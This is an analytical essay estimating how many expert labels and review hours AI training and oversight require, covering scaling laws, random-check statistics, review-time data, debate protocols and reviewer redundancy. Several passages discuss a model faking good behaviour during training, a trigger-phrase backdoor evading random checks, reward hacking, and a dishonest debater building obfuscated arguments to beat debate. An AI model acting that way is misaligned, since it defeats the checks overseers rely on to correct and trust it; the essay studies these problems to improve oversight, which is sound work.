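There is good evidence that larger pre-trained models learn more from the same number of labels. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) measured how much extra data a model would have needed to perform equally well without pre-training. It found that pre-training in effect multiplies the size of the dataset used afterwards, and that when this dataset is small, the benefit grows with the size of the model. If the multiplier were ten, a pre-trained model would need 30,000 examples to match a model trained from scratch on 300,000. The study measured how well models predicted text, though, and learning an expert's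 standards may work differently. *Llama 2* provides more direct evidence, since its larger reward models were more accurate than smaller ones trained on similar amounts of preference data.

Pre-training may not be able to replace labels entirely. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits the error L that remains after fine-tuning, meaning further training on a narrower dataset, with the formula

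L = (A × P^−α + G) × F^−β + L₀

P is the amount of pre-training data, F is the amount of fine-tuning data, and L₀ is the error that no amount of training removes. A, α and β are constants that the researchers estimate from experiments. G is the "transfer gap", which measures how poorly pre-training carries over to the task. Solving for F gives the data required to reach a chosen error:

F = ((A × P^−α + G) / (L − L₀))^(1/β)

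As pre-training grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and F falls towards (G / (L − L₀))^(1/β), but not below it. If G is large, a lot of labelling is needed even with unlimited pre-training. The experiments used a single model with 2.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and a different formula might fit better.

Hilton's boldest argument is that a small number of labels might be enough, because a capable enough model already understands what people want. For such a model, the instruction to act as its users intend contains very little information, so the labels would only need to point it at an idea it has already learned. InstructGPT offers some support, because it sometimes followed non-English instructions and could summarise code even though Ouyang and colleagues had included very few examples of either in its training.

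A commenter on Hilton's post saw a danger in waiting until the model is that capable. A model that understands the instruction but doesn't yet follow it may already have some other goal, and could use its understanding to fake good behaviour during training. Another commenter pointed out that many different models, some good and some bad, can fit the same data. These objections mean that a developer who trained on a few hundred labels would want much stronger evidence that the training had worked, but they don't show that more labels would help.

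Developers can also reduce the number of labels they need by choosing which solutions to label. Lightman and colleagues chose wrong solutions that their current reward model rated highly, because each was certain to contain a mistake the model had missed. They estimated that one label chosen this way was as useful as 2.6 random ones. The experiment behind this estimate used a large reward model instead of human labellers, because human labelling would have cost too much. They also tried repeatedly updating the model that chose the solutions, but this was unstable and gave no further gain.

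Demonstrations are a clearer case of falling demand. Meta stopped collecting them for Llama 2 at 27,540, after finding that the model's own answers were often as good as human-written ones. It suggested putting more effort into collecting preference labels instead.

### Why the count could rise

Developers have not always collected fewer labels as learning became more efficient. Published totals rose from 33,000 ranked prompts for InstructGPT to 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 about a year later, and the accuracy of Meta's reward models was still improving when the data ran out. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. If going from 10,000 labels to 20,000 adds two percentage points, the next two points take another 20,000 labels, and the two after that take 40,000 more. A company that wants a slightly better model can therefore quickly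 use up any savings from sample efficiency.

Hilton expects a high count mainly because a reward carries little information. The philosopher Toby Ord quantifies this in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). During most of pre-training, each new token (a word or part of a word) gives the model about three bits of information. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model gets at most one bit per episode. A long chain of reasoning runs to more than 10,000 tokens, and a long software task could take a million, so the information per token can be as much as a million times lower than in pre-training.

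The maximum of one bit applies only if the model succeeds half the time. If its success rate is p, a verdict carries on average

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p) bits

An expert's pass/fail verdict provides an average of one bit of information when the model succeeds 50% of the time, 0.47 bits at 90%, and 0.08 bits at 99%. At 99%, the model would need about 12 verdicts to receive one bit, so the last improvements in reliability could require the most expert labels.

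Ord calls these figures upper bounds on what a model could learn. Partial scores could carry more than one bit, and knowing whether a task succeeded may be more useful than knowing the next word of a hastily written forum comment. Ord guesses that reinforcement learning can still make models very good at the tasks developers train on, but gives them less of the broad ability that comes from pre-training.

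The relevant figure for N is information per label, because tokens take no expert time until someone reads them. More detailed labels can carry more information. If an expert marks the first mistake in a ten-step solution or reports none, there are 11 possible results, so the label carries up to 3.5 bits, compared with at most one bit for a right-or-wrong verdict on the whole solution. Llama 2's annotators chose between two answers and rated the strength of their preference on four levels, so each comparison had eight possible responses and carried at most three bits. By that measure, one comparison carries no more information than one token of pre-training text, and all 1.4 million comparisons carry no more than about a million words of it.

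That small amount was still enough to help turn a text predictor into a useful chatbot. Labels mostly select among things a model can already do, which takes much less information than learning from scratch. A reward model can also reuse each label across many episodes. Ord's argument is therefore stronger as a warning about computing costs than as evidence that N must be enormous. But it does suggest that asking an expert to study a month-long project and then record only "pass" or "fail" wastes most of what the expert learned.

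Specialised work could also increase the number of labels needed. Hilton expects people to want models to do harder and more specialised tasks, which could increase the information needed to describe good behaviour. OpenAI developed ChatGPT Health with help from 260 physicians, according to Becker's *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI* (2026). Meta made its prompts more complex after each round of Llama 3's training and focused on areas where the model lagged. If 200 specialties each needed 1,000 labels and labels for one didn't help with another, N would be 200,000.

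Some of what a reward model learns in one subject carries over to others. Lightman and colleagues tested a reward model trained on maths solutions on recent exams in maths, physics and chemistry. Using it to choose among 100 attempts at each chemistry question gave a correct answer 80% of the time, compared with 72% for taking the most common answer. But surgery and contract law have less in common than school chemistry and school maths, so the 200,000 could shrink a great deal or hardly at all.

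Replacing people with machines also has limits. Meta generated more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples for Llama 3, but found that training its largest model on that model's own output didn't help and could make it worse. The output became useful once Meta ran the code and fed the errors back to the model. Most professional work has no comparable automatic test. Meta also had earlier versions of the model grade code, but keeping only the examples with perfect scores at first lowered performance, mainly because it removed too many difficult problems.

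*DeepSeek-R1* reports a related failure called reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what the score was meant to measure. Because longer training with its preference-based reward could lead to this, DeepSeek used that reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage. Methods for labelling individual reasoning steps have their own errors. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) describes human step labels as costly and hard to agree on, and a common automatic substitute as noisy. That substitute has a model continue from each step many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. The paper proposes generating labels with formal checking tools instead, which again suits mathematics better than medicine.

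Interconnects, however, argues that synthetic data ruins models only in contrived experiments that throw away the original data. Meta's experience is consistent with this, since its synthetic data worked well after filtering. The danger is machine-made labels that nobody has checked, and one way to check them is against a sample of expert judgments.

The evidence that a given skill will need fewer labels is stronger than the evidence that a whole training run will. A range of several thousand to about a million expert training labels per run seems defensible. The low end assumes that programs or AI graders handle nearly everything, and the high end assumes a dataset like Llama 2's, but labeled by experts instead of ordinary annotators.

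### Labels for random checks

Experts can also label a random sample of outputs to estimate how often the model fails. The number of labels this requires depends little on how efficiently models learn.

Suppose the model fails at some unknown rate q, and reviewers check n outputs without finding a failure. Each output has a chance of 1 − q of being fine, so the chance that all n are fine is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which a completely clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

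(1 − q)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − q) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When q is small, ln(1 − q) is very close to −q, so

q ≈ 3/n

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence therefore takes 3,000 checks with no failures, and ruling out 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000. Adding these to the 30,000 training labels in the earlier example would raise N to 33,000 or 330,000. At 99% confidence, the bound rises from 3/n to 4.6/n, so ruling out 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,600 checks. If the sample contains one failure, the 95% bound is about 4.7/n, and a developer who planned on 3,000 checks could claim only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 630.

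The rule assumes that reviewers fix the sample size beforehand and draw the sample at random from the kinds of task the claim covers. It also assumes that failures are independent, that the model doesn't change, and that it behaves the same way when people are checking. A model that misbehaves only after a rare trigger phrase could pass every check if the phrase never came up.

Reviewers also have to recognise every failure they see, which is hard to guarantee when the model is better at the task than they are. If they catch only a fraction d of failures, the bound becomes 3/(n × d). At d = 0.5, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 6,000 checks. If they can't recognise a certain kind of failure at all, no number of checks will rule it out.

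Published audits are much smaller than this. For *PRO-Step* (2026), the researchers labelled 50 of the model's attempts themselves and agreed with the AI labeller on 84% of steps. Even if they had found no failures in the 50, the failure rate per attempt could still have been 6%. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* found errors in 10.2% of the 450 labels it audited. Treating the labels as independent gives a 95% range of roughly 7% to 13%, but they came from only 150 examples, so the true range is probably wider. Audits of this size can show that a labelling method is roughly as good as its developers hoped, but they are too small to estimate the rate of failures that happen once in 10,000 attempts.

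The rule doesn't depend on the total number of outputs, so 3,000 checks bound the failure rate equally well for five million episodes or five billion. But the number of failures that could remain grows with the size of the run. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a run of 5.3 million episodes could contain 5,300 bad ones. The bound is also an average over the whole sample. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 in each of 20 professions, reviewers would need 3,000 checks per profession, or 60,000 in total.

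Training labels usually can't double as random checks, because developers choose them for being informative. For example, the wrong solutions that Lightman and colleagues selected can't be used to estimate how often the model was wrong overall. Developers can train on the random checks, but this changes the model, and the bound then applies only to the earlier version.

An AI grader that filters outputs could reduce the number of expert checks needed to establish a very low failure rate. If it reliably catches nine in ten failures, a developer aiming for 1 in 100,000 needs to show only that failures before filtering are rarer than 1 in 10,000, which takes 30,000 checks that find no failures. If the grader catches all of 30 known failures, the same rule shows that it misses no more than about 10%. Confidence in the combined claim is then below 95%, since either bound could be wrong. But at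 a rate of 1 in 10,000, finding 30 natural failures would take about 300,000 checks, as many as the filter was meant to avoid. Developers would have to construct failures instead, and the grader may catch those more easily than real ones.

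## How long one expert judgment takes

Review time, t, ranges from about a minute for choosing between two short summaries to tens of hours for grading an attempt to reproduce a research paper. Papers on training usually report the number of labels but not how long each one took. Much of the evidence on long reviews therefore comes from tests of finished models, in which researchers paid people to grade whole pieces of professional work.

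### Measured review times

Judgments of short texts are the quickest. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), annotators took an average of 61.5 seconds to choose between two summaries, 182.5 seconds to write a critique of a summary, and 195.5 seconds to write an ideal summary themselves. Choosing therefore took about a third as long as writing a summary, but critiquing took only 7% less time than writing one.

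Reading can take longer than judging. OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) estimates 2.5 minutes to read a passage, another 1.5 to compare two summaries of it, and 4 to write one. People typically made three comparisons per passage, so each should have taken about 2.3 minutes, including its share of the reading time. In practice, each took 1.8 minutes. An expert who judges several outputs about the same contract or codebase could save time in the same way.

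Whole pieces of professional work take much longer to judge. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations, with deliverables such as spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. Experts in each occupation ranked the work without being told which pieces came from a model. Monitoring software recorded an average of 109 minutes for an expert's first review of a task. The experts reported that doing the task takes a professional 404 minutes, so reviewing took 27% as long. Elsewhere the paper gives a mean of 9.49 hours for doing the same 220 tasks, which would lower the share to 19%.

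*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on 240 freelance projects, including architecture, game development and video, that had taken people 28.9 hours on average. Evaluators needed 11.4 minutes to decide whether a reasonable client would accept an AI's version, less than 1% of the time the project took people. Comparing two AI versions took 17.4 minutes.

Most of that work was easy to reject. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects, about 36% of deliverables were incomplete, and 18% had corrupted files. If a project called for an eight-minute video and the agent delivered eight seconds, an evaluator could reject it immediately. Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluators to agree less often as AI work grew more complex, and suggested longer reviews by more experienced people. For a model that matches experts, 11.4 minutes is probably much too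 low an estimate of the time each review would take.

The longest reviews come from *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), in which AI agents tried to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Grading one attempt took an expert tens of hours. The rubrics contain about 416 pass-or-fail items per paper, and an expert who knows the paper should need less than 15 minutes for each. At the full 15 minutes per item, grading an attempt would take 104 hours. People with machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% on three of the papers after 48 hours of work, so a grader who spent 24 hours on one attempt would have worked half as long as they did.

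| Source | What people judged | Who judged | Review time | Time to do the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* | Which of two short summaries is better | Annotators | 61.5 seconds | 195.5 seconds |
| *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* | Which of two summaries of a passage is better | Human labellers | 1.5 minutes, plus 2.5 for reading | 4 minutes, plus 2.5 for reading |
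| Mazeika and colleagues | Whether a client would accept a freelance project | Trained workers and subject experts | 11.4 minutes | 28.9 hours |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Deliverables from 44 occupations | Experts in the occupation | 109 minutes | 404 minutes |
| Starace and colleagues | An attempt to reproduce a research paper | Experts | Tens of hours | Several days at least |

### Why an estimate needs the mean

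Total judging time is the number of reviews multiplied by their mean length, which can be far from the median. Suppose 90 reviews take 1 hour each and 10 take 40 hours each. The total is 490 hours, 400 of which go to the ten long reviews. The mean is 4.9 hours and the median is 1 hour, so a developer who budgeted with the median would set aside 100 hours, about a fifth of what the work requires.

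Real task times are skewed in the same way, though less extremely. The 220 tasks in Patwardhan and colleagues' data have a mean of 9.49 hours and a median of 5. Their full set of 1,320 tasks has a mean of 8.63 hours, a median of 4, and a maximum of 605. The freelance projects have a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5. These are times for doing the work, but if reviewing takes a constant fraction of that time, review times are equally skewed.

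A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, often fits data like these. Its mean is

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms. For the freelance projects the mean is 2.5 times the median, which makes σ about 1.36. With that σ, the longest tenth of the projects would account for 53% of all the hours.

Small pilot studies can miss the long reviews. If one review in ten takes 40 hours, a pilot of 20 reviews has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of including none of them, in which case the developer would conclude that t is 1 hour. Time limits can also hide long reviews. Mazeika and colleagues asked evaluators to spend at most 20 minutes on each accept-or-reject decision, so their average can't show how long a complete check would have taken.

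### Three assumptions about longer tasks

Developers want models to do projects that last weeks or months, and there are hardly any measurements of how long it takes to review one. A modeller therefore has to assume how t depends on T, the time a person would need to do the task. Three simple possibilities are

- fixed review time: t = c
- a constant fraction of the task: t = f × T
- a fraction that rises towards the whole: t = T² / (T + k)

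In the last formula, k is the task length at which reviewing takes half as long as doing the work. Review is comparatively quick for tasks much shorter than k, and takes nearly as long as the task itself for tasks much longer than k. Other curves would behave the same way, but this one is easy to calculate.

Setting the constant in each formula from Patwardhan and colleagues' averages, 109 minutes of review for a 404-minute task, gives c = 1.8 hours, f = 0.27 and k = 18 hours. The table applies these values to an 8-hour working day and a 160-hour working month.

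| Assumption | Review of a one-day task | Review of a one-month task |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed review time | 1.8 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Constant fraction | 2.2 hours | 43 hours |
| Fraction that rises towards the whole | 2.5 hours | 144 hours |

The three assumptions give almost the same estimate for the one-day task, but their estimates for the one-month task differ by a factor of 80. More data on day-long tasks would therefore do little to show which assumption is right.

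A fixed review time is reasonable when only the outcome matters and it is easy to see, such as whether a repaired machine runs. A developer can also impose one with a time limit, but reviewers may then miss problems that take a long time to find, as Shlegeris described. A constant fraction of working time suits work that a reviewer reads from start to finish, since a contract with twice as many clauses takes about twice as long to read. But the fraction is uncertain, as the freelance projects suggest 0.7% instead of 27%, which would cut the review of a month's work from 43 hours to about one.

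The fraction could rise with task length because the parts of a project have to fit together. A project with 20 times as many parts has about 400 times as many pairs of parts that might conflict. The grading times from Starace and colleagues are also weak evidence for a rising fraction. For a 48-hour task, the formulas predict reviews of 1.8, 13 and 35 hours, and the "tens of hours" their graders took is closest to the last, which assumes a rising fraction. The evidence is weak because those graders worked through hundreds of separate criteria, while Patwardhan and colleagues' experts gave an overall ranking.

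### Projects that take years to check

Ryan Greenblatt argues that people may need about as long to review some projects as to do them. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Redwood Research, 2026), Greenblatt considers a developer that wants to test AI systems before handing them almost all safety research and strategy. An AI that works 50 times as fast as people could finish a three-year project in about three weeks, but Greenblatt thinks that in at least some fields, people would need several years, or at least many months, to check it.

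The argument is about work that isn't much easier to check than to produce. Messy conceptual research and philosophy, unlike formal proofs, require a reader to absorb a lot of context before judging whether the conclusions hold. At 1,800 hours a year, one label would take 5,400 hours if the review lasted three years, or 1,350 if it lasted nine months. Either review would take far longer than the AI spent on the work.

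Spending more hours on a judgment may not make it reliable. Greenblatt expects that in fields such as philosophy, no amount of additional effort will produce a highly accurate answer. A model trained on experts' judgments in those fields might reproduce their mistakes.

Greenblatt gives no measurements, and the claim covers only some fields. An expert who spends six months learning the background to one project can also use it for the next related one, much as OpenAI's labellers read a passage once for three comparisons. The average time per project over ten related projects could then be well below the time for the first.

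Greenblatt mainly suggests that developers avoid depending on such reviews. They could test AI systems on comparable problems that people already understand well, or see whether the systems can reproduce unpublished research. They could also vary the length of training tasks and the quality of oversight, then measure how well good behaviour carries over to harder cases. Experts would spend their time on work they can check, and developers would have to extrapolate to the rest.

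### Debate and the single disputed step

Some work requires knowledge the reviewer doesn't have, and more time wouldn't help. Debate between two AI systems is meant to make such work checkable. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prove in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that, under certain assumptions, the number of human judgments needed doesn't grow with the length of the work. If those assumptions hold, it would be right to assume a fixed review time even for very long projects.

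In the simplest version, the first AI writes out every step of its work and predicts what a person would say wherever a step calls for human judgment. The second AI points to one step that it says is wrong, and an expert judges only that step. The first AI loses if the step is wrong and wins otherwise.

If the first AI is honest, none of its steps are wrong, so every challenge fails. A dishonest AI must have made at least one wrong step, because correct steps would have led to the correct answer. The second AI can point to that step. Suppose the work has 10,000 steps and an expert needs five minutes to judge each one. Checking them all would take about 833 hours, but in the debate the expert judges only the challenged step, which takes five minutes.

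The method is called "doubly" efficient because it also limits how much computing the honest AI needs. For work with T steps, that amount grows in proportion to T × log T, only slightly faster than T, even if the dishonest AI has unlimited computing power.

The proof has a second version for questions on which people disagree. In one example, the first AI reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. It excludes one and predicts that three-quarters of people would see a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the second AI objects, human raters judge the question, and the first AI wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

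That version can require a huge number of raters. The number of answers to collect is

192 × d² × log(100), where d = 150 × K

K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to individual judgments. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the conclusion changes by less than K points. At K = 1, the formula gives about 20 million answers for a single disputed step. Constants in such proofs are often larger than necessary, but the judge does have to detect errors as small as 1/600 in the predicted share. Even an ordinary opinion poll would need about 350,000 answers for a margin of error that small.

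"Constant" means only that the number of answers doesn't grow with the task. Even this can fail, because the number rises with the square of K, and in the worst case K grows in proportion to the length of the work. A developer who accepted a margin of ten percentage points would need only about 100 answers, but would lose the guarantee.

*Debate is efficient with your time*, a later paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), shows that a judge can decide a debate about a calculation with s elementary steps by reading only log₂(s) + 3 bits of it. For a million steps that is about 23 bits, of which 20 identify the step the second AI disputes and 3 are needed to check it. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited ability. It also measures the judge's work in bits rather than hours, and an expert may need an hour to give a one-bit answer about whether a study is flawed.

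Debate saves expert time only if the AI can write out its work in steps that a person could judge. Both AIs must also predict human judgments accurately, and the expert must judge the disputed step correctly. If the expert needs a week of background reading to judge that step, debate doesn't reduce that time.

### When neither AI can find the error

An AI may reach an answer through steps that no person could judge, such as applying patterns learned from an enormous amount of text. A version of the reasoning that people could follow might exist but be too long to write out. Recursive debate is meant to avoid this problem by expanding only the part in dispute.

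Suppose the AI's argument has 1,000 steps, and each would expand into 1,000 steps that a person could check, for a million in total. In a recursive debate, a second AI disputes one of the original steps, the first AI expands only that step, and the second AI picks one step from the expansion for the expert to check. The first AI therefore writes out 2,000 steps instead of a million.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains how a dishonest AI can defeat this by constructing an argument with a false step that neither AI can locate, which researchers call an obfuscated argument. The standard example uses the product of two large secret primes. To convince the judge that this number is prime, the dishonest AI divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains none. At most two of those claims are false.

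The second AI can use a fast test to show that the number isn't prime. But finding a false claim requires finding one of the factors, which is extremely hard for large numbers. If it picks a range at random, it has at most a 0.2% chance of picking a false claim. If it misses, the judge finds nothing wrong and sides with the dishonest AI. Being certain of catching the lie would require checking all 1,000 ranges in full, which removes the saving from recursion.

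*Debate Update*, BlueDot Narrated's audio version of a 2020 post by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, describes the same problem in tests with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find, and Barnes and Christiano had no fix.

One possible remedy is for the second AI to multiply two primes of its own and ask a fresh copy of the first AI, which hasn't seen the debate, whether the product has any factors. If the copy claims there are none, the second AI reveals them. This test works only if the copy can't tell the planted problem from a real one, and for some kinds of problem a convincing plant is too hard to make. A commenter asked why the copy wouldn't just answer "I don't know". The reply was that nobody yet knew how to make this protocol work.

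Debate also assumes two equally capable AIs, at least one of which is truthful. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) calls this potentially unrealistic and proposes using one AI and random checks. The method applies when the conclusion would hold even if a small fraction ε of the human answers behind it were wrong. To change the conclusion, the AI would have to falsify more than that fraction, so a random sample of the answers would probably expose it.

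In the most efficient version of the method, the number of checks grows in proportion to 1/ε, however long the work is. If the conclusion can tolerate errors in 1% of the answers, the 3/n rule for random checks suggests a sample of about 300. The method also uses cryptography to stop the AI from changing its answers once it knows which ones the expert will check.

A few wrong judgments might well be acceptable in a review of several hundred studies, but often not in a contract, where one clause can change someone's obligations. When a conclusion depends on every answer being right, the expert has to check every answer, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

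### Specialists who rule out answers

Some questions cross several fields, so no single expert can answer them. A heart specialist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure it isn't heart disease. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama use such partial judgments to measure how often an AI is right without anyone knowing all the correct answers (*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, 2025).

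The method applies to multiple-choice questions in which each option falls in a different specialist's field. The researchers pick one specialist at random for each question and ask whether their option is correct. If the specialist says yes, the researchers have the answer. Otherwise they have ruled out only that option, and they check whether the AI had chosen it.

Let K now be the number of options, q the share of these "no" cases in which the AI avoided the option that the specialist ruled out, and A the AI's accuracy. Because the researchers pick the specialist at random, the option ruled out is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 incorrect ones, whichever wrong answers the AI favours. When the AI is wrong, the chance that the specialist ruled out exactly its choice is therefore 1/(K − 1), which gives

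1 − q = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

A = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With four options per question, an AI that avoids the excluded option 90% of the time answers 70% of the questions correctly (3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7).

Ruling out one option gives less information than identifying the right one, so the method needs more labels. To match the precision of n full answers, it needs

n × (1 + (K − 2)/A)

exclusions. For an AI that is right 80% of the time, that is 3.5 exclusions per full answer with four options and 23.5 with twenty. If experts could also give full answers, the method would save time with four options only when an exclusion took less than 29% as long. Many exclusions probably would, since a skin specialist can dismiss a case of chest pain in seconds. The stronger reason to use the method is that on some questions nobody can give the full answer at all.

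Yin and colleagues showed on finance and medical benchmarks that a model's accuracy can be estimated from partial judgments. They also used the estimates to guide an automated search for better AI agents, so partial judgments can help with training as well as testing.

The method needs a list of options that can be divided neatly between specialties, and a research plan or a long report has no such list. Specialists can also miss errors that involve more than one field. A heart specialist and a kidney specialist might each approve their own part of a treatment plan even though the drugs in the two parts are dangerous together.

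## Repeated reviews and supporting work

Having two experts judge every item doubles the judging hours, and having three triples them. The extra reviews help most when reviewers make different mistakes, but for many purposes the hours are better spent judging new items.

### What a second and third reviewer add

Suppose every item has one right verdict, pass or fail, and each reviewer reaches it with probability p, independently of the others. With three reviewers, the majority is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are. Any one of the three could be the one who is wrong, and each of those cases has probability p² × (1 − p). The majority's accuracy is therefore

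M = p³ + 3p² × (1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

For reviewers who are right 80% of the time, that is 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

| One reviewer | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |

If each reviewer is independently right with probability p, replacing one reviewer with a majority vote of three changes accuracy by p × (1 − p) × (2p − 1), which is zero when p is 50% and negative below that. Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about voting, is based on the same arithmetic. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay calling for experiments on human judges, cites the theorem to explain why majority votes can improve weakly good judgments and worsen weakly bad ones. Careful reviewers can be right less than half the time if a model's wrong answers are more convincing than its right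 ones.

The hours needed to remove each error also rise as reviewers are added. If a review takes two hours and reviewers are 80% accurate, one reviewer judges 1,000 items in 2,000 hours and gets 200 wrong. Three reviewers take 6,000 hours and get 104 wrong, which is about 42 extra hours for each error removed. Going from three to five reviewers removes another 46 errors at about 87 hours each.

A developer can call the third reviewer only when the first two disagree, which gives the same verdicts as a three-way vote but takes fewer reviews. At 80% accuracy, two reviewers agree on 68% of items (0.8² + 0.2²), so the average item needs 2.32 reviews instead of three.

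### Mistakes that reviewers share

Real reviewers went to similar schools and read the same textbooks, so their mistakes overlap. Suppose they all get the same 10% of items wrong, and each independently gets eight-ninths of the rest right. Each reviewer is still right 80% of the time, but a majority of three is right only 86.9% of the time and a majority of five 89.0%. Adding more reviewers cannot raise this above 90%, because they all miss the same 10% of items.

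Average accuracy can also hide items on which majority voting makes labels less accurate. If reviewers are right 90% of the time on the easier four-fifths of the items and 40% of the time on the hardest fifth, their average accuracy is again 80%. Taking the majority of three reviews raises overall accuracy to 84.8%, but lowers it from 40% to 35.2% on the hardest items, where an expert is most needed.

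AI-written work may be especially likely to produce shared mistakes, because it goes wrong in unfamiliar ways. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* quotes Mohammed Abouzaid, a mathematician who helps run First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems. Abouzaid found AI proofs hard to check partly because they contain errors that nobody who understood the terms would make. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that referees in the project's second round often found solutions that explained routine steps in detail but glossed over the hardest ones. Some solutions cited papers that don't contain the claimed results. Three referees who all take citations on trust will all miss that error. Asking one of them to check only citations would probably help more than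 adding a fourth referee.

### One label each on more items

Even reviewers whose mistakes are independent may be more useful judging separate items. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) study how best to use a fixed number of labels to find the more accurate of two classifiers. A classifier sorts items into categories, such as an AI grader that passes or fails a model's work. With 3,000 labels, a developer choosing between two graders could have three people judge each of 1,000 items or one person judge each of 3,000. They prove that, when the total number of labels is large enough, one label per item gives the best chance of picking the better classifier.

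A shortcut shows why. Labelling errors shrink the measured gap between the classifiers in proportion to 2p − 1. Taking a majority of three restores some of the gap, multiplying it by

(2M − 1) / (2p − 1) = 1 + 2p × (1 − p)

Taking the majority vote of three labels per item widens the gap by a factor of 1.32 at 80% accuracy, and never by more than 1.5. Spreading the labels over three times as many items leaves the gap unchanged but divides the random noise in it by √3, or about 1.73, which is always the larger improvement. This shortcut only compares bounds on the chance of error, so the full proof takes much more work.

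The theorem applies to yes-or-no labels that are right more often than not and whose errors are independent across reviewers. Those errors must not favour the worse classifier, as they might if that classifier had learned from the same faulty labels. Item difficulty also must not be skewed in a way that makes majority votes unusually helpful to the better classifier. The proof covers only large budgets, but Dorner and Hardt also calculated exact probabilities for nearly five billion smaller cases and found no exception.

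Unlabelled items must also cost almost nothing, and expert work often breaks this condition. Preparing one of the research prompts that Sharma and colleagues assembled took about 28 hours. If preparing an item takes c hours and reviewing it takes t, the shortcut favours three reviews over one when

1.32² / (c + 3t) > 1 / (c + t)

which works out to c being more than about 1.7 times t, for reviewers who are right 80% of the time. With two-hour reviews, three reviewers would be worth paying for on any item that took more than about three and a half hours to prepare. Further attempts by a model at an existing task cost only computing, so one label each is the better default for those, although attempts at the same task tend to resemble one another.

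The result is about comparing finished classifiers, and the evidence on training them is mixed. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) added errors to the labels on a set of handwritten digits. The noisier the labels, the more a classifier gained from relabelling old examples compared with labelling new ones. But Dorner and Hardt cite experiments on fine-tuning language models in which, with realistic labelling errors, new examples helped more than repeat labels. One label per training item therefore looks sensible when reviewers are right 80% of the time and much less safe when they are right 60% of the time.

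Repeated reviews are still worthwhile when a single verdict matters in itself. The theorem is about averages over thousands of items, so it doesn't help someone decide whether to accept one proof or release one model. Repeated reviews are also worthwhile for answer keys, because a mistake in a key affects the scoring of every attempt at that question. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made about 26 attempts at each question, so one wrong answer in the key would have corrupted about 26 scores.

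Measuring how often reviewers err also requires repeated reviews, since disagreement can be seen only when at least two people judge the same item. Dorner and Hardt recommend first collecting several labels per item on a small sample, using the disagreements to improve the instructions and the choice of reviewers, and then switching to one label per item. They make an exception for measuring a single classifier's exact error rate.

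When randomly checking for rare failures, reviewing each item once usually takes fewer reviews in total than reviewing each item twice. If one reviewer catches half of all failures, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 6,000 checks that find no failures. Two independent reviewers would together catch three-quarters, which cuts the number of items to 4,000 but raises the number of reviews to 8,000. Anything the first reviewer flags is still worth a second review, because a false alarm would otherwise be counted as a failure.

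A developer who followed this advice might have one expert judge 90% of the items and three judge the other 10%, for an average redundancy of 1.2. Using 1.2 instead of 2 in the earlier example would lower its total from 180,000 hours to 108,000.

### How often experts agree

The best data on professional work implies roughly the 80% used in these examples. Experts who graded the same deliverables for Patwardhan and colleagues agreed 70.8% of the time, counting a tie against a clear preference as half agreement. If there were always a right answer and experts made mistakes independently, each would be right about 82% of the time (the solution to p² + (1 − p)² = 0.708). Shared mistakes would make the true figure lower, and some of the disagreement was surely about taste. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's, so it may fall further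 as models improve.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time on whether a client would accept an AI's freelance project. But two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects, the best agent's success rate, would agree 95% of the time, so the figure is weak evidence of how well people would agree on good work.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected from chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two experts judged sources using standards that other people had drafted. They reached an alpha of 0.83 on the type of source and 0.69 on a second standard, just above the researchers' minimum of 0.67.

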